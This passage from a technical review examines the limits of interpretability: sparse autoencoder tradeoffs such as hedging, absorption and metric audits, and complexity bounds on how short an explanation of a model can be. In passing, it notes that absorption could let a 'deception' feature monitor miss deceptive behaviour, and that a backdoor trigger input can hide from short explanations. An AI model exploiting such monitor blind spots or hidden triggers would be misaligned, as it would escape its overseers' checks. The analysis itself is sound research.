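With two features, no monosemantic SAE can get its error below 0.20. A third feature would remove that limit, but the SAE would still need a higher rate than the merged version. The average input contains 0.72 concepts, so an error of 0.12 requires a rate of at least 0.72 − 0.12 = 0.60, a third more than the merged version uses. Mencattini and colleagues call this difference a "rate tax".

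They work out similar conditions for other arrangements. If only one feature may be active at a time, merging salt and pepper needs only pᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼₖ > pⱼ, so a tighter rate limit favours merging. A narrow SAE may also do best with one feature for salt and pepper together and another for salt alone. This is an example of feature splitting, which researchers had mostly associated with wide dictionaries.

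### Joint occurrence and correlation

The left side of the inequality is the probability that salt and pepper are both present, and the right side is the probability of salt without pepper. Merging therefore gives a lower error exactly when more than half of the inputs that contain salt also contain pepper.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence matters and that correlation, which earlier work had emphasised, is at best a proxy. For example, if salt and pepper each appear in 60% of inputs, independently, their correlation is zero, but merging them helps because they appear together in 36% of inputs and salt appears without pepper in only 24%. If salt appears in 10% of inputs and pepper in 4%, always with salt, the correlation is 0.61, but merging them hurts because salt appears without pepper in 6% of inputs and with it in only 4%.

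The first case occurs only with very common concepts, though. If pepper appears in less than half of all inputs but in more than half of those with salt, the two are positively correlated. So for rare concepts, a positive correlation is necessary but not sufficient for merging under this rule.

The threshold of one half also comes from the assumption that features reconstruct whole concepts. A real salt feature can add a fraction a of the pepper direction. If the feature fires exactly when salt is present and the SAE has no bias, the error is smallest at a = P(pepper | salt), so any joint occurrence leads to some mixing. Standard SAEs do have a bias, which can supply a constant amount of pepper. The best fraction is then

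a = P(pepper | salt) − P(pepper | no salt).

This is zero when the concepts are independent and negative when they are negatively correlated. The earlier emphasis on correlation is right for an SAE with a bias and adjustable strengths.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, observed this pattern in SAEs with one feature and two concepts. When the concepts were independent, the feature learned one of them cleanly, and the bias took up the other at a strength of 0.2, that concept's probability. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the second concept was less common alongside the first than without it, the feature contained a negative amount of the second, even though the two sometimes occurred together. The researchers call this mixing "hedging".

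A stronger sparsity penalty could prevent hedging between weakly correlated concepts, because a mixed feature fires slightly more often than a single-concept one. The stronger penalty didn't help when one concept implied the other or when the correlation was negative. When the SAE had a feature for each concept, it learned both correlated and anti-correlated concepts correctly.

### An experiment with overlapping directions

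Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions and an average of about 0.6 concepts per input. They allowed between one and eight active features, penalized polysemanticity at a range of strengths, and repeated the training with seven random seeds. Tightening any one of the three budgets worsened the SAEs' best achievable results on the other two, and the strictest limit on polysemanticity produced a staircase. In a smaller run with four concepts and three features, an SAE's features started out nearly clean but rotated into mixtures as its error fell.

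The first theorem already guarantees the direction of these effects for the true frontier, so the informative result is that there was a measurable tradeoff at all. Twenty directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the tradeoff also appears outside the case that the sharper theorems cover. But this crowding is itself a form of superposition, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of concepts occurring together.

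### Counting bits instead of features

The rate in this theory treats a feature from a dictionary of ten the same as one from a dictionary of ten million. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count bits instead. If L features are active out of a dictionary of N, and each activation takes B bits to record, the description length is at most about

L(B + log₂ N).

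In one SAE trained on GPT-2, a small early language model, 65 of 25,000 features are active on a typical token. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its activation, so describing the token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Exactly one feature would be active for each input, the fewest possible, but the dictionary merely looks up the input. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, which is the product of 7 and 1,999. Their own formula adds these numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. The SAE has the shortest description either way, although the comparison favors the SAE because it loses 7% of the variance.

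These figures exclude the dictionary, which the sender has to transmit only once. At 7 bits per number, it takes 25,000 × 768 × 7, or about 134 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the layer directly, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. A computer can process that much text easily, but a person would still have to learn what 25,000 features mean.

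Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose the size of the dictionary. They fix the permitted error and train SAEs of different sizes that all reach it. They round the activations as coarsely as the error allows, add up the entropies of the features, and pick the SAE with the smallest total. On handwritten digits, narrow dictionaries needed many active features, which looked like small fragments or blurs. Very wide dictionaries memorised whole digits, and specifying which feature was active took many bits. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes shared by many digits. This result is encouraging, but it rests on how the features look in one simple dataset. The method also needs SAEs with nearly equal errors, so it can't choose the number of active features for a dictionary of fixed size.

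Splitting features can reduce the number of active features but increase the number of bits needed per input. Suppose concepts A and B each hold for 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each, or three features that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-feature version always averages fewer active features. If A and B are independent, however, it takes 0.95 bits per input, compared with 0.94 for the two-feature version. If they hold together for 8% of inputs, it takes only 0.69 bits. The three-feature version takes fewer bits once more than about a quarter of the inputs with A also have B.

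Both versions contain the same information, so encoding all the features jointly would take the same number of bits for either. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead encode each feature separately, so that a reader can understand each one without looking at the others. This adds the features' total correlation to the bit count, which is why the two versions differ. Minimising the bit count therefore discourages splitting for concepts that rarely occur together, but still favours a combined feature for concepts that often do.

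### Features with unexpected gaps

Dependence between concepts has a different effect when one concept implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. The feature fired on most such words but not on "short", where a separate "short" feature fired instead. The direction of the "short" feature included some of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of it.

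The researchers checked that the model depended on this component. Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect.

They call this absorption. Activating one feature instead of two on "short" makes the description sparser without making it less accurate. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the main feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces it. Someone monitoring a model with a "deception" feature could miss cases of deception in the same way, because the examples that activate the feature don't show that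 it fails to activate on others.

Absorption reduces the number of active features, but it doesn't always reduce the number of bits needed to encode them. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal, and half of those mention a bird. A readable SAE, with separate features for "animal" and "bird", averages 0.15 active features per input. An SAE with absorption has one feature for birds, which also carries the animal direction, and one for other animals, so it averages only 0.10, a third fewer. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the readable version can nevertheless take fewer bits if the sender encodes "bird" only when "animal" is active. In this example it takes h(0.1) + 0.1 × h(0.5) = 0.569 bits, under 1% less than the 2h(0.05) = 0.573 bits for the version with absorption. If the sender encodes "animal" and "bird" separately, the readable version takes 0.755 bits, more than the version with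 absorption.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued the training, and checked how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. In one example they added a single feature, which came to detect style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction detected an attribute used to link to style sheets. Hedging fell steeply as the width grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but never reached zero.

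Matryoshka SAEs illustrate the conflict between reducing absorption and reducing hedging. Their training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input without the rest, so a general feature there cannot easily stay inactive on inputs where a more specific feature fires. This limits absorption, but the first part is itself a narrow SAE, which makes hedging more likely. Chanin and colleagues showed that, in the encoder, hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature, while absorption subtracts some. In a toy model, the two effects nearly cancelled when the first part's loss had a weight of 0.25. Adjusting the weights also improved several scores on Gemma, though a single weight cannot always balance every concept.

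### Too few active features

SAEs can mix concepts even when the dictionary is large enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with 50 features on a toy model with 50 correlated concepts in perpendicular directions, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features mixed concepts and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same limit. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore favor the SAE that mixed concepts.

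They also prove that when the limit is below the number of concepts actually present, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so some small change towards mixing concepts always reduces the error. They confirmed this in a model with five concepts, two of them present on average. They started an SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average, and training moved it away.

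With 11 active features, the SAE in the larger model recovered all 50 concepts despite their correlations. Under these conditions, single-concept features required no more active features than are needed to list the concepts present. With 18 active features, the SAE again mixed some concepts. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because an SAE that uses at most 18 features can be at least as clean as the cleanest that uses at most 11, but training didn't find such an SAE.

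Nobody knows the true number of active features per token for a language model. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the directions in the dictionary overlap on average, since mixed features tend to share components. In the toy model, the overlap was smallest at the true number. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active features per token, and SAEs near that point also did best on over 100 classification tasks where the classifier uses only a few features. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features per token. The measure is better at detecting numbers that are too low than at finding the best one, because the overlap sometimes hardly changes over a wide range.

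Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined these difficulties in a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*. They generated artificial activity from 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features on it. They scored each feature as a detector of its best-matching concept with F1, which combines the share of the feature's detections that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences it detects. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached about 0.88 despite reconstructing the activity poorly. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so those concepts were linearly readable. The shortfall came from the SAEs, which had no labels and a quarter as many features as concepts.

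The SAEs that reconstructed best choose features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over, but they recovered the concepts poorly. When the researchers packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstructions improved further while their features got worse. More powerful decoding, such as the multi-step SAE that Vompa proposes, could have the same problem if it is trained only to reconstruct.

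### Testing the metrics used on real SAEs

Nobody can calculate P for a real network, because the true concept directions are unknown. Researchers use substitute metrics, many of which belong to a suite called SAEBench. Mencattini and colleagues audited nine substitutes on SAEs trained on Gemma. They took every pair in which one SAE was lower than the other on rate or distortion and no higher on either. They expected that SAE to be at least as polysemantic as the other. The violation rate is the share of these pairs that a metric ranks in the opposite order, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is chance. They also calculated a rank correlation between the combined budgets and each metric, signed so that +1 is ideal.

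| Metric | What it tests | Violation rate, TopK | Rank correlation, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a written description predicts when a feature fires | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning | Whether switching features off removes chosen knowledge | 0.76 | −0.54 | 0.79 |
| Disentanglement | Whether features control one attribute separately from others | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
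| SCR | Whether switching features off removes a misleading association | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| TPP | Whether switching features off harms the probe for one class only | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 |
| Isolation | Whether changing one attribute leaves others alone | 0.52 | +0.11 | 0.78 |
| Absorption | How often specific features absorb a general one | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | How many features share one concept | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 |
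| Sparse Probing | Whether a few features suffice to classify text | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 |

Mencattini and colleagues infer that none of the metrics clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that AutoInterp, the most expensive, is the furthest off. But the theorem doesn't support their audit, because it constrains the cleanest SAE within each budget, while the audit compares individual SAEs. A badly trained SAE can have more active features, larger errors and more mixed features than a good one. A perfect measure of polysemanticity would rank the two correctly, and the audit would count that ranking as a violation.

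The choice of pairs makes this worse. Among well-trained SAEs of the same design and width, those with more active features have smaller errors, so no pair qualifies. Most qualifying pairs therefore contain SAEs that differ in something else, such as width or training quality. AutoInterp's violation rate of 0.89 could mean that SAEs which reconstruct more accurately with fewer active features are also easier to describe.

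Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmarks more directly by comparing their scores with the truth on 35 SAEs trained on artificial data from SynthSAEBench. Sparse Probing did fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with dictionary accuracy for concepts that the SAEs could be expected to represent at least in part. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting, and SCR gave a perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma, some versions of both TPP and SCR scores fell as training went on. AutoInterp needs real text, so Chanin could not check it against known concepts. Its score varied by only about 0.5% between repeated runs, so random noise is unlikely to explain its result in the other audit.

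Small improvements are hard to detect even with the better metrics. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each on Gemma. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the variants from the randomness of training, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The metrics ranked very different SAEs in broadly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between metrics, but the correlation was 0.08 for the similar variants.

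## How short an explanation can be for a given error

The limits on sparse autoencoders may not apply to other kinds of explanation. Rao considers every kind by treating an explanation of a model f as a simpler function g that takes the same inputs and gives similar outputs. The length of the explanation is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(g).

### The error curve and the complexity gap

Two quantities describe the tradeoff between length and error:

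ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any g with K(g) ≤ k,

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k that allows an error of at most δ.

The minimum error achievable with k bits and the minimum length κ_f(δ) needed for an error of δ describe the same curve, because k bits are enough for an error of δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ). The error can be an average over inputs or the largest error on any input. Allowing more bits never increases the minimum error, which is zero at K(f) bits because the model can serve as its own explanation.

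Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, if g is simpler than f by more than a constant, the two functions differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). This proof uses only the definition of Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't need the constant.

The theorem holds even if the explanation and the model differ on only one input. Suppose a model looks at pictures of 100 black-or-white pixels and answers "yes" when the top-left pixel is black, except on one randomly chosen picture, where it gives the opposite answer. Storing that picture adds about 100 bits to the model's shortest program. An explanation that leaves it out is much shorter than the model and is wrong on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures. That error could matter a great deal if somebody planted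 the picture as a secret trigger. The theorem applies equally to this model and to one whose short explanations are nearly always wrong.

Rao tries to turn the gap into an amount of error. The worst-case error must be at least the smallest distance between one of the model's outputs and any other possible output. For yes-or-no answers, this again means at least one wrong answer. If outputs can be any real number, the smallest distance is zero, so the bound only requires the error to be at least zero. Rao also argues that the average error must be positive whatever the distribution of inputs, but this is false if the model's complexity lies in inputs that never occur. If the trigger picture never occurs, for example, the short rule has an average error of zero. The theorem is therefore a weak basis for Rao's conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted capability, human-readable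 explanations and negligible error.

### Random truth tables

It is more useful to ask how fast the error falls as the explanation gets longer. The simplest case to calculate is a yes-or-no function of n on-off inputs, which is a table of N = 2ⁿ answers. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each answer. Rao's theorem on random functions states that, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every explanation of up to about N − n bits gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. On this account, an explanation would have to be almost as long as the table to be much use.

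A simple counterexample to this is an explanation that copies the first three quarters of the table and fills the last quarter with whichever answer is more common there. At least half of the filled-in answers are right, so at most an eighth of the whole table is wrong. For n = 10, the table has 1,024 answers, and this explanation takes 769 bits plus a short fixed program.

The best explanations are far shorter than that. A random table is a run of fair coin tosses, for which the rate-distortion function is 1 − h(δ) bits per toss. The lengths for n = 10, ignoring lower-order terms, are as follows.

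| Share of answers wrong | Bits per answer | Bits for 1,024 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 941 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 544 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 193 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 30 |

Shannon's formula concerns averages over many tables, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, prove a result that holds for every individual table. A "ball" is the set of all tables that differ from a given one in at most a share δ of their answers. They show that about 2^(N(1 − h(δ))) balls, times a factor that grows only polynomially with N, are enough to cover all possible tables. A short program can find such a set of balls, so an explanation only has to give the number of a ball that contains the table. For 1,024 answers, the polynomial factor adds about 15 bits. Rao's theorem is therefore wrong for every table.

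The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly calculates that a fixed explanation matches at least three quarters of a random table with probability at most e^(−N/8), which is 2^(−0.18N). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of at most k bits, so the probability that any of them does this well is below

2^(k+1) × 2^(−0.18N).

This product is tiny when k is well below 0.18N. Rao sets k close to N and asserts that the second factor outweighs the first, but the product is then about 2^(0.82N), and an upper limit on a probability is useless when it exceeds 1. The argument does prove that almost every random table keeps an error of at least a quarter for explanations of up to about 0.18N bits. A sharper estimate of the same probability raises this to 0.19N, which is about the length that the covering argument shows is enough, so the 193 bits can't be reduced by much.

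### Tables with regularities

The error curve of a table that isn't random can look very different. Vereshchagin and Vitányi had already defined the same curve for individual strings of bits, and they prove that it can take almost any shape that starts and ends in the right places and never falls too steeply. In one of their examples, the best explanation with about 0.08N bits gets a third of the answers wrong, and comparatively few more bits reduce this to a sixth. For a table with 20 inputs and about a million answers, this drop comes at around 86,000 bits. A random table of that size would need about 281,000 more bits for the same improvement.

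This matters for Rao's advice to choose the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. Rao argues that returns diminish beyond that point, citing another theorem, which states that for smooth functions each added bit eventually reduces the error by no more than the bit before it. The theorem is trivially true, because once an explanation is as long as the model, its error is zero and stays zero. At shorter lengths, the theorem doesn't rule out that a slightly longer explanation would be much better.

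Vereshchagin and Vitányi also give a more encouraging example, a picture of a cross with random noise added. They use ordinary compression software to approximate the shortest description. An exact description of the noisy picture takes about 3,100 bits, but the best description with about 250 bits differs from the original, clean cross in only three pixels. Beyond that length the error falls much more slowly, because the additional bits record noise. If a model followed a compact rule with scattered exceptions, the error of its explanation would follow a similar curve, and the explanation could stop at the length where the error starts to fall more slowly.

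### Smooth functions

Many models output numbers that change gradually as the inputs change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most Lt. For a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, Rao constructs an explanation by dividing the space of inputs into mᵈ equal cubes and giving one output for each, the model's output at the centre. No point of a cube is further than √d/(2m) from its centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). Making m just large enough to bring this down to δ gives

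κ_f(δ) = O((L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ)),

where the logarithm pays for writing down each output. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs take 64 cubes and ten inputs take 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

This shows only that one method of explanation becomes very long. To show that every method does, Rao states that for every L-Lipschitz function of d inputs, an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least the order of L × 2^(−k/d). But a function that always outputs 0.5 is L-Lipschitz for every L, and a very short program reproduces it exactly. The proof wrongly assumes that every L-Lipschitz function varies within a region by the maximum possible amount. Even if the bound held, it wouldn't support Rao's claim that the length has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Solving for k at an error of δ gives about d log₂(L/δ), which grows linearly with d and is about 33 bits for ten inputs and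 L/δ = 10.

The correct result dates from 1959, when Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov worked out the metric entropy of Lipschitz functions. The metric entropy of a class of functions is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover the class. It is therefore the number of bits needed to specify, for any function in the class, an approximation that is never off by more than δ. For functions of d inputs with Lipschitz constant L, it grows like (L/δ)ᵈ.

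Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, gives an elementary proof that no shorter explanation suffices for the hardest functions. The proof divides the input space into mᵈ cubes and considers functions that, in each cube, are either zero or a pyramid-shaped bump with slope L. There are 2^(mᵈ) such functions. If the cubes are just wide enough for each bump to be higher than 2δ, any two of these functions differ by more than 2δ somewhere, so no explanation can be within δ of both. Each function therefore needs its own explanation. There are fewer than 2^(mᵈ) strings shorter than mᵈ bits, so at least one function needs an explanation of mᵈ bits or more.

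For L = 1 and δ = 0.01, there is room for m = 24 bumps along each input. The hardest function of one input then needs at least 24 bits, and the hardest function of three inputs needs 13,824. With ten inputs the number is 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion bits, which is eight terabytes. (Distance here means the largest change in any single input.)

Vozmishchev also proves that, for a fixed number of inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, a length of order (L/δ)ᵈ + log(1/δ) is always enough. Rao's additional logarithmic factor is unnecessary because neighbouring points have similar outputs. For a function of one input, the explanation can record how the slope changes from one grid point to the next, and each change is a whole number between −4 and 4, which fits into four bits. The separate log(1/δ) term is for recording the function's overall height, which is necessary even for a constant function.

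The counting argument applies to explanations in any language, including programs that calculate their numbers instead of listing them. In practice, the choice of language can still greatly affect their length. One of Vozmishchev's formulas takes 1,878 bits in a language that can express repetition and 70,343 bits in one that can't.

Real inputs usually fill only a small part of the space available to them, and this can lower the upper bound. Rao shows that if the data have an intrinsic dimension d_B, the exponent in the bound is d_B instead of d, at least when the model is Lipschitz. If a model has 1,000 inputs but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. The bound can still be large, since ten dimensions were enough for the eight terabytes above. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) states the general rule that the metric entropy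 of Lipschitz functions is exponentially larger than that of their inputs. Roughly speaking, if it takes 40 bits to say where an input lies, it takes 2⁴⁰ bits to describe the hardest function of such inputs.

These lower bounds concern the hardest function in a class. Many Lipschitz functions of ten inputs, such as their average, have very short programs.

### Explaining one neighbourhood

People often want to know only why a model gave a particular answer. A local explanation is enough for this, and it has to match the model only for inputs within some radius r of the one in question. If r is at most δ/L, the model's output changes by at most δ within that radius, so a single number suffices as the explanation. With L = 1, δ = 0.01 and a radius of 0.005, that number can be the output rounded to the nearest hundredth, which takes seven bits however many input variables the model has.

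Rao's theorem also states that the length grows only like log(Lr/δ) for larger neighbourhoods. The proof divides a large neighbourhood into about (Lr/δ)ᵈ small ones and describes a program that finds the right small neighbourhood and returns its output. Its bit count includes r, δ and L but omits the outputs. The program must also store or calculate these, which takes many bits for the hardest functions. A neighbourhood with a radius of 0.1 has room for four of Vozmishchev's bumps along each of the ten inputs, so the hardest function needs at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, bits there, which is far fewer than 63 trillion but far more than seven.

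Local explanations can therefore be far shorter than global ones, mainly because they cover much less. It would take 10²⁰ neighbourhoods with a radius of 0.005 to fill the space of ten inputs, and a seven-bit explanation of one gives no information about the others. Rao cites the theorem as a justification for popular methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one around a single input. The valid part of the proof justifies such methods only when the neighbourhood is small enough for the complex model's output to be nearly constant. A linear model can be accurate over a larger area if the complex model is nearly linear there, which has to be checked case by case.

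### Bounds for imitating a network

Other researchers have tried to derive limits for networks from their size. *Understanding Interpretability by generalized distillation in Supervised Classification* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2021) starts from distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the answers of a "teacher". It defines how interpretable the teacher is relative to a given student, which doesn't have to be short or readable to a person.

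Their bounds are for networks built from ReLU neurons, which divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a linear function in each. A network with C regions can assign c classes to them in up to c^C ways, and Agarwal and colleagues call this number the network's entropy, H. The teacher's interpretability is the share of its entropy that the student can account for, which works out as

min(1, H_student / H_teacher).

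Shannon's entropy would be the logarithm of such a count. Without the logarithm, moderate differences between networks become huge. If the teacher has 20 regions, the student has 10, and there are ten classes, the teacher's interpretability is 10¹⁰/10²⁰, or one ten-billionth, whereas the ratio of the logarithms would be one half.

Realistic networks have far more regions than this. In one experiment, a student with 256 neurons in a single hidden layer imitated a teacher with 960 neurons in four layers, on 784-pixel images. The average-case formula estimates the number of regions as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. This makes the theoretical interpretability practically zero, although the measured score stabilized as the student saw more of the teacher's answers.

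Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical values are far from the measured ones, and attribute the gap to the exponential estimates of the number of regions. Better estimates might not close it, because the measured scores come from a different formula, which uses the probabilities that the student assigns to each class before and after training. The measurements may be more useful than the bounds. For example, a combination of three simple models (a decision tree, a logistic regression and a support vector machine) imitated a small image network better than more complex combinations did.

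### Finite models of continuous systems

Engineers who check the safety of machines such as self-driving cars face a similar tradeoff. They often replace a continuous system with a finite abstraction, which divides the system's possible states into cells and records which cells can follow which. The abstraction allows everything the real system can do, so if no path in the abstraction reaches a dangerous state, the system is safe. With too few cells, the abstraction allows many paths the real system cannot take.

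The doubling map, a standard example of chaos, shows how quickly this happens. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Suppose an abstraction divides this range into four equal cells. A number in the first cell, between 0 and 0.25, moves to somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so it could be in either of the first two cells. After one more step it could be in any of the four, so knowing the starting cell no longer helps predict the current one.

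Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, use rate-distortion theory to calculate how many cells an abstraction needs. They measure the error D as the squared distance between the system's true path and the furthest path that the abstraction allows, averaged over time and over starting points. For a state with n dimensions, they prove that the number of cells must be at least

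constant × D^(−n/2),

where the constant depends on the system and on the length of the paths. Halving the typical distance between the paths divides D by four and multiplies this minimum by 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions. The constant is larger for systems whose paths have higher entropy. For the doubling map, with fine enough cells, the smallest error that the theory allows is half of the smallest error that any abstraction achieves, so the bound is close to the truth.

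Unlike the worst-case result for smooth functions, this bound applies to every system that meets its assumptions, even one that never moves, because cells are still needed to identify where the system started. But a system that needs many cells can have a short explanation. "Nothing moves" describes the motionless system completely, and the rule for the doubling map fits on one line. An abstraction has to be large because it tracks the system's states, and a person can understand the rule without being able to track them.

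### What program length leaves out

Program length has the opposite problem, since a program can be short and still be impossible for anyone to follow. Rao's definition doesn't limit how long a program may run. A program that contains the rules of chess and searches every possible continuation would fit on a few pages and play perfectly. By this measure it is simpler than any large chess-playing network, but no computer could finish the search, and reading the program doesn't show why a particular move is good.

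Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, there is also no general way to calculate κ_f(δ) for a given model. Vereshchagin and Vitányi used compression software for the noisy cross, knowing that they could not determine its error relative to the true shortest description. Failing to find a short and accurate explanation of a network therefore does not show that none exists.

The lower bounds avoid this problem by counting. They show that a large class of functions must contain some with no short explanation, without identifying which ones. Random functions are a poor model of trained networks, which take far fewer bits to describe. A random yes-or-no function of 100 black-or-white pixels takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, bits, while a network with a million 16-bit weights takes at most about 16 million. Even 16 million bits is far more than anybody could read. Counting arguments cannot determine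 whether reproducing 95% of a particular network's answers would take a thousand bits or millions.

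## Model performance against explanation length in a complex world

Counting arguments treat a network as an arbitrary function, but developers train networks to predict something. If a network predicts a complicated world well, it must contain some of that complexity, and so must a complete explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang (2026) turn this idea into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, concluding that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

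In a talk on the paper, Suzuki and Wang give examples that each lack one of these. A model that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and complete explanation, but it performs badly. A model that only has to repeat the prompt performs perfectly and is just as easy to explain, because the task is simple. A capable chatbot's source code and weights are a complete explanation of it, but nobody can understand that explanation.

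### The four conditions

The model gives each possible answer y to an input x a probability Q(y|x). Suzuki and Wang measure performance by the log-perplexity of the correct answer, −log₂ Q(y|x), averaged over inputs. The log-perplexity is 3 bits if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, and zero if the probability is 1.

Faithfulness is defined using a program, fixed in advance, that interprets explanations. An explanation is completely faithful if the program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible answer to any desired precision. Requiring only that different models have different explanations would not be enough, because arbitrary serial numbers would then qualify. The definition can also cover a network's internal activity if that activity is counted as part of the output.

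They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and leave interpretability otherwise undefined. They support this assumption with figures on how much people can read and memorise. A long, repetitive explanation can be easy to follow, but a short program can replace it, so a proof that no short explanation exists also rules out explanations of this kind. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) likewise argues that a complete list of a network's matrices generally shouldn't count as an informative algorithm for the network, because an algorithm should be succinct.

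The complexity of the environment is the average of C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the correct answer y when given x. Suzuki and Wang show that a more obvious measure, the complexity of the whole distribution of correct answers, doesn't work. If we move a tiny amount of probability in a simple distribution onto one answer that takes a million bits to describe, the new distribution also takes about a million bits to describe, because comparing it with the old one reveals that answer. Yet a model that still uses the old distribution performs almost perfectly and has a short explanation.

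### The inequality and its proof

The theorem states that the log-perplexity of an answer plus the length of a completely faithful explanation is at least the complexity of the answer, apart from smaller terms. If b is the length of the explanation in bits,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + b + 2 log₂(b + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the question or the answer. The same holds for averages over any distribution of questions and answers.

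The proof builds a program that prints the answer:

1. The interpretation program uses the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities for all possible answers.
2. These probabilities yield a code. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as wide as the answer's probability, and name an answer by a binary fraction inside its segment. Wide segments need few digits. In Suzuki and Wang's version, the code for y takes at most −log₂ Q(y|x) + 4 bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 takes at most 7.
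3. A fixed decoder, the explanation and the code for y together form a program that prints y when given x. By definition, it cannot be shorter than C(y|x).

The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the code begins, and c accounts for the fixed programs. The argument uses only the model's probabilities, so it applies to any kind of model and to explanations in any language.

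### How long an explanation the theorem requires

For a single question, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. As Grünwald and Vitányi note, a program can always contain the full answer and print it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of the answer plus a constant. If a model is certain of its answer, "the model gives this answer" is a completely faithful explanation of about that length. Anyone who can read the answer can read this explanation, but it gives no reason for the answer.

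A completely faithful explanation may have to be much longer, because it must also reproduce the model's probabilities for every other answer. The extra length would come from the complexity of those probabilities (an instance of Rao's complexity gap), and this inequality doesn't show how large that complexity is.

The theorem also requires very little of the explanation when answers are random. Suppose a question asks for the results of 20 future coin tosses. No model can have an average log-perplexity below 20 bits, and a typical result has a complexity of about 20 bits. The log-perplexity alone therefore satisfies the inequality, and the explanation can simply be "every result is equally likely". Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality would never constrain the explanation if the answers' complexity were replaced with their entropy, because the average log-perplexity is always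 at least the entropy.

They respond with Proposition 7, which states that the average complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount. The proof uses a world with a single question, whose answer is always the same string. If the string has no description shorter than a million bits, its complexity is at least a million bits, although the answer's entropy is zero. A perfect model has a log-perplexity of zero, so its explanation needs about a million bits.

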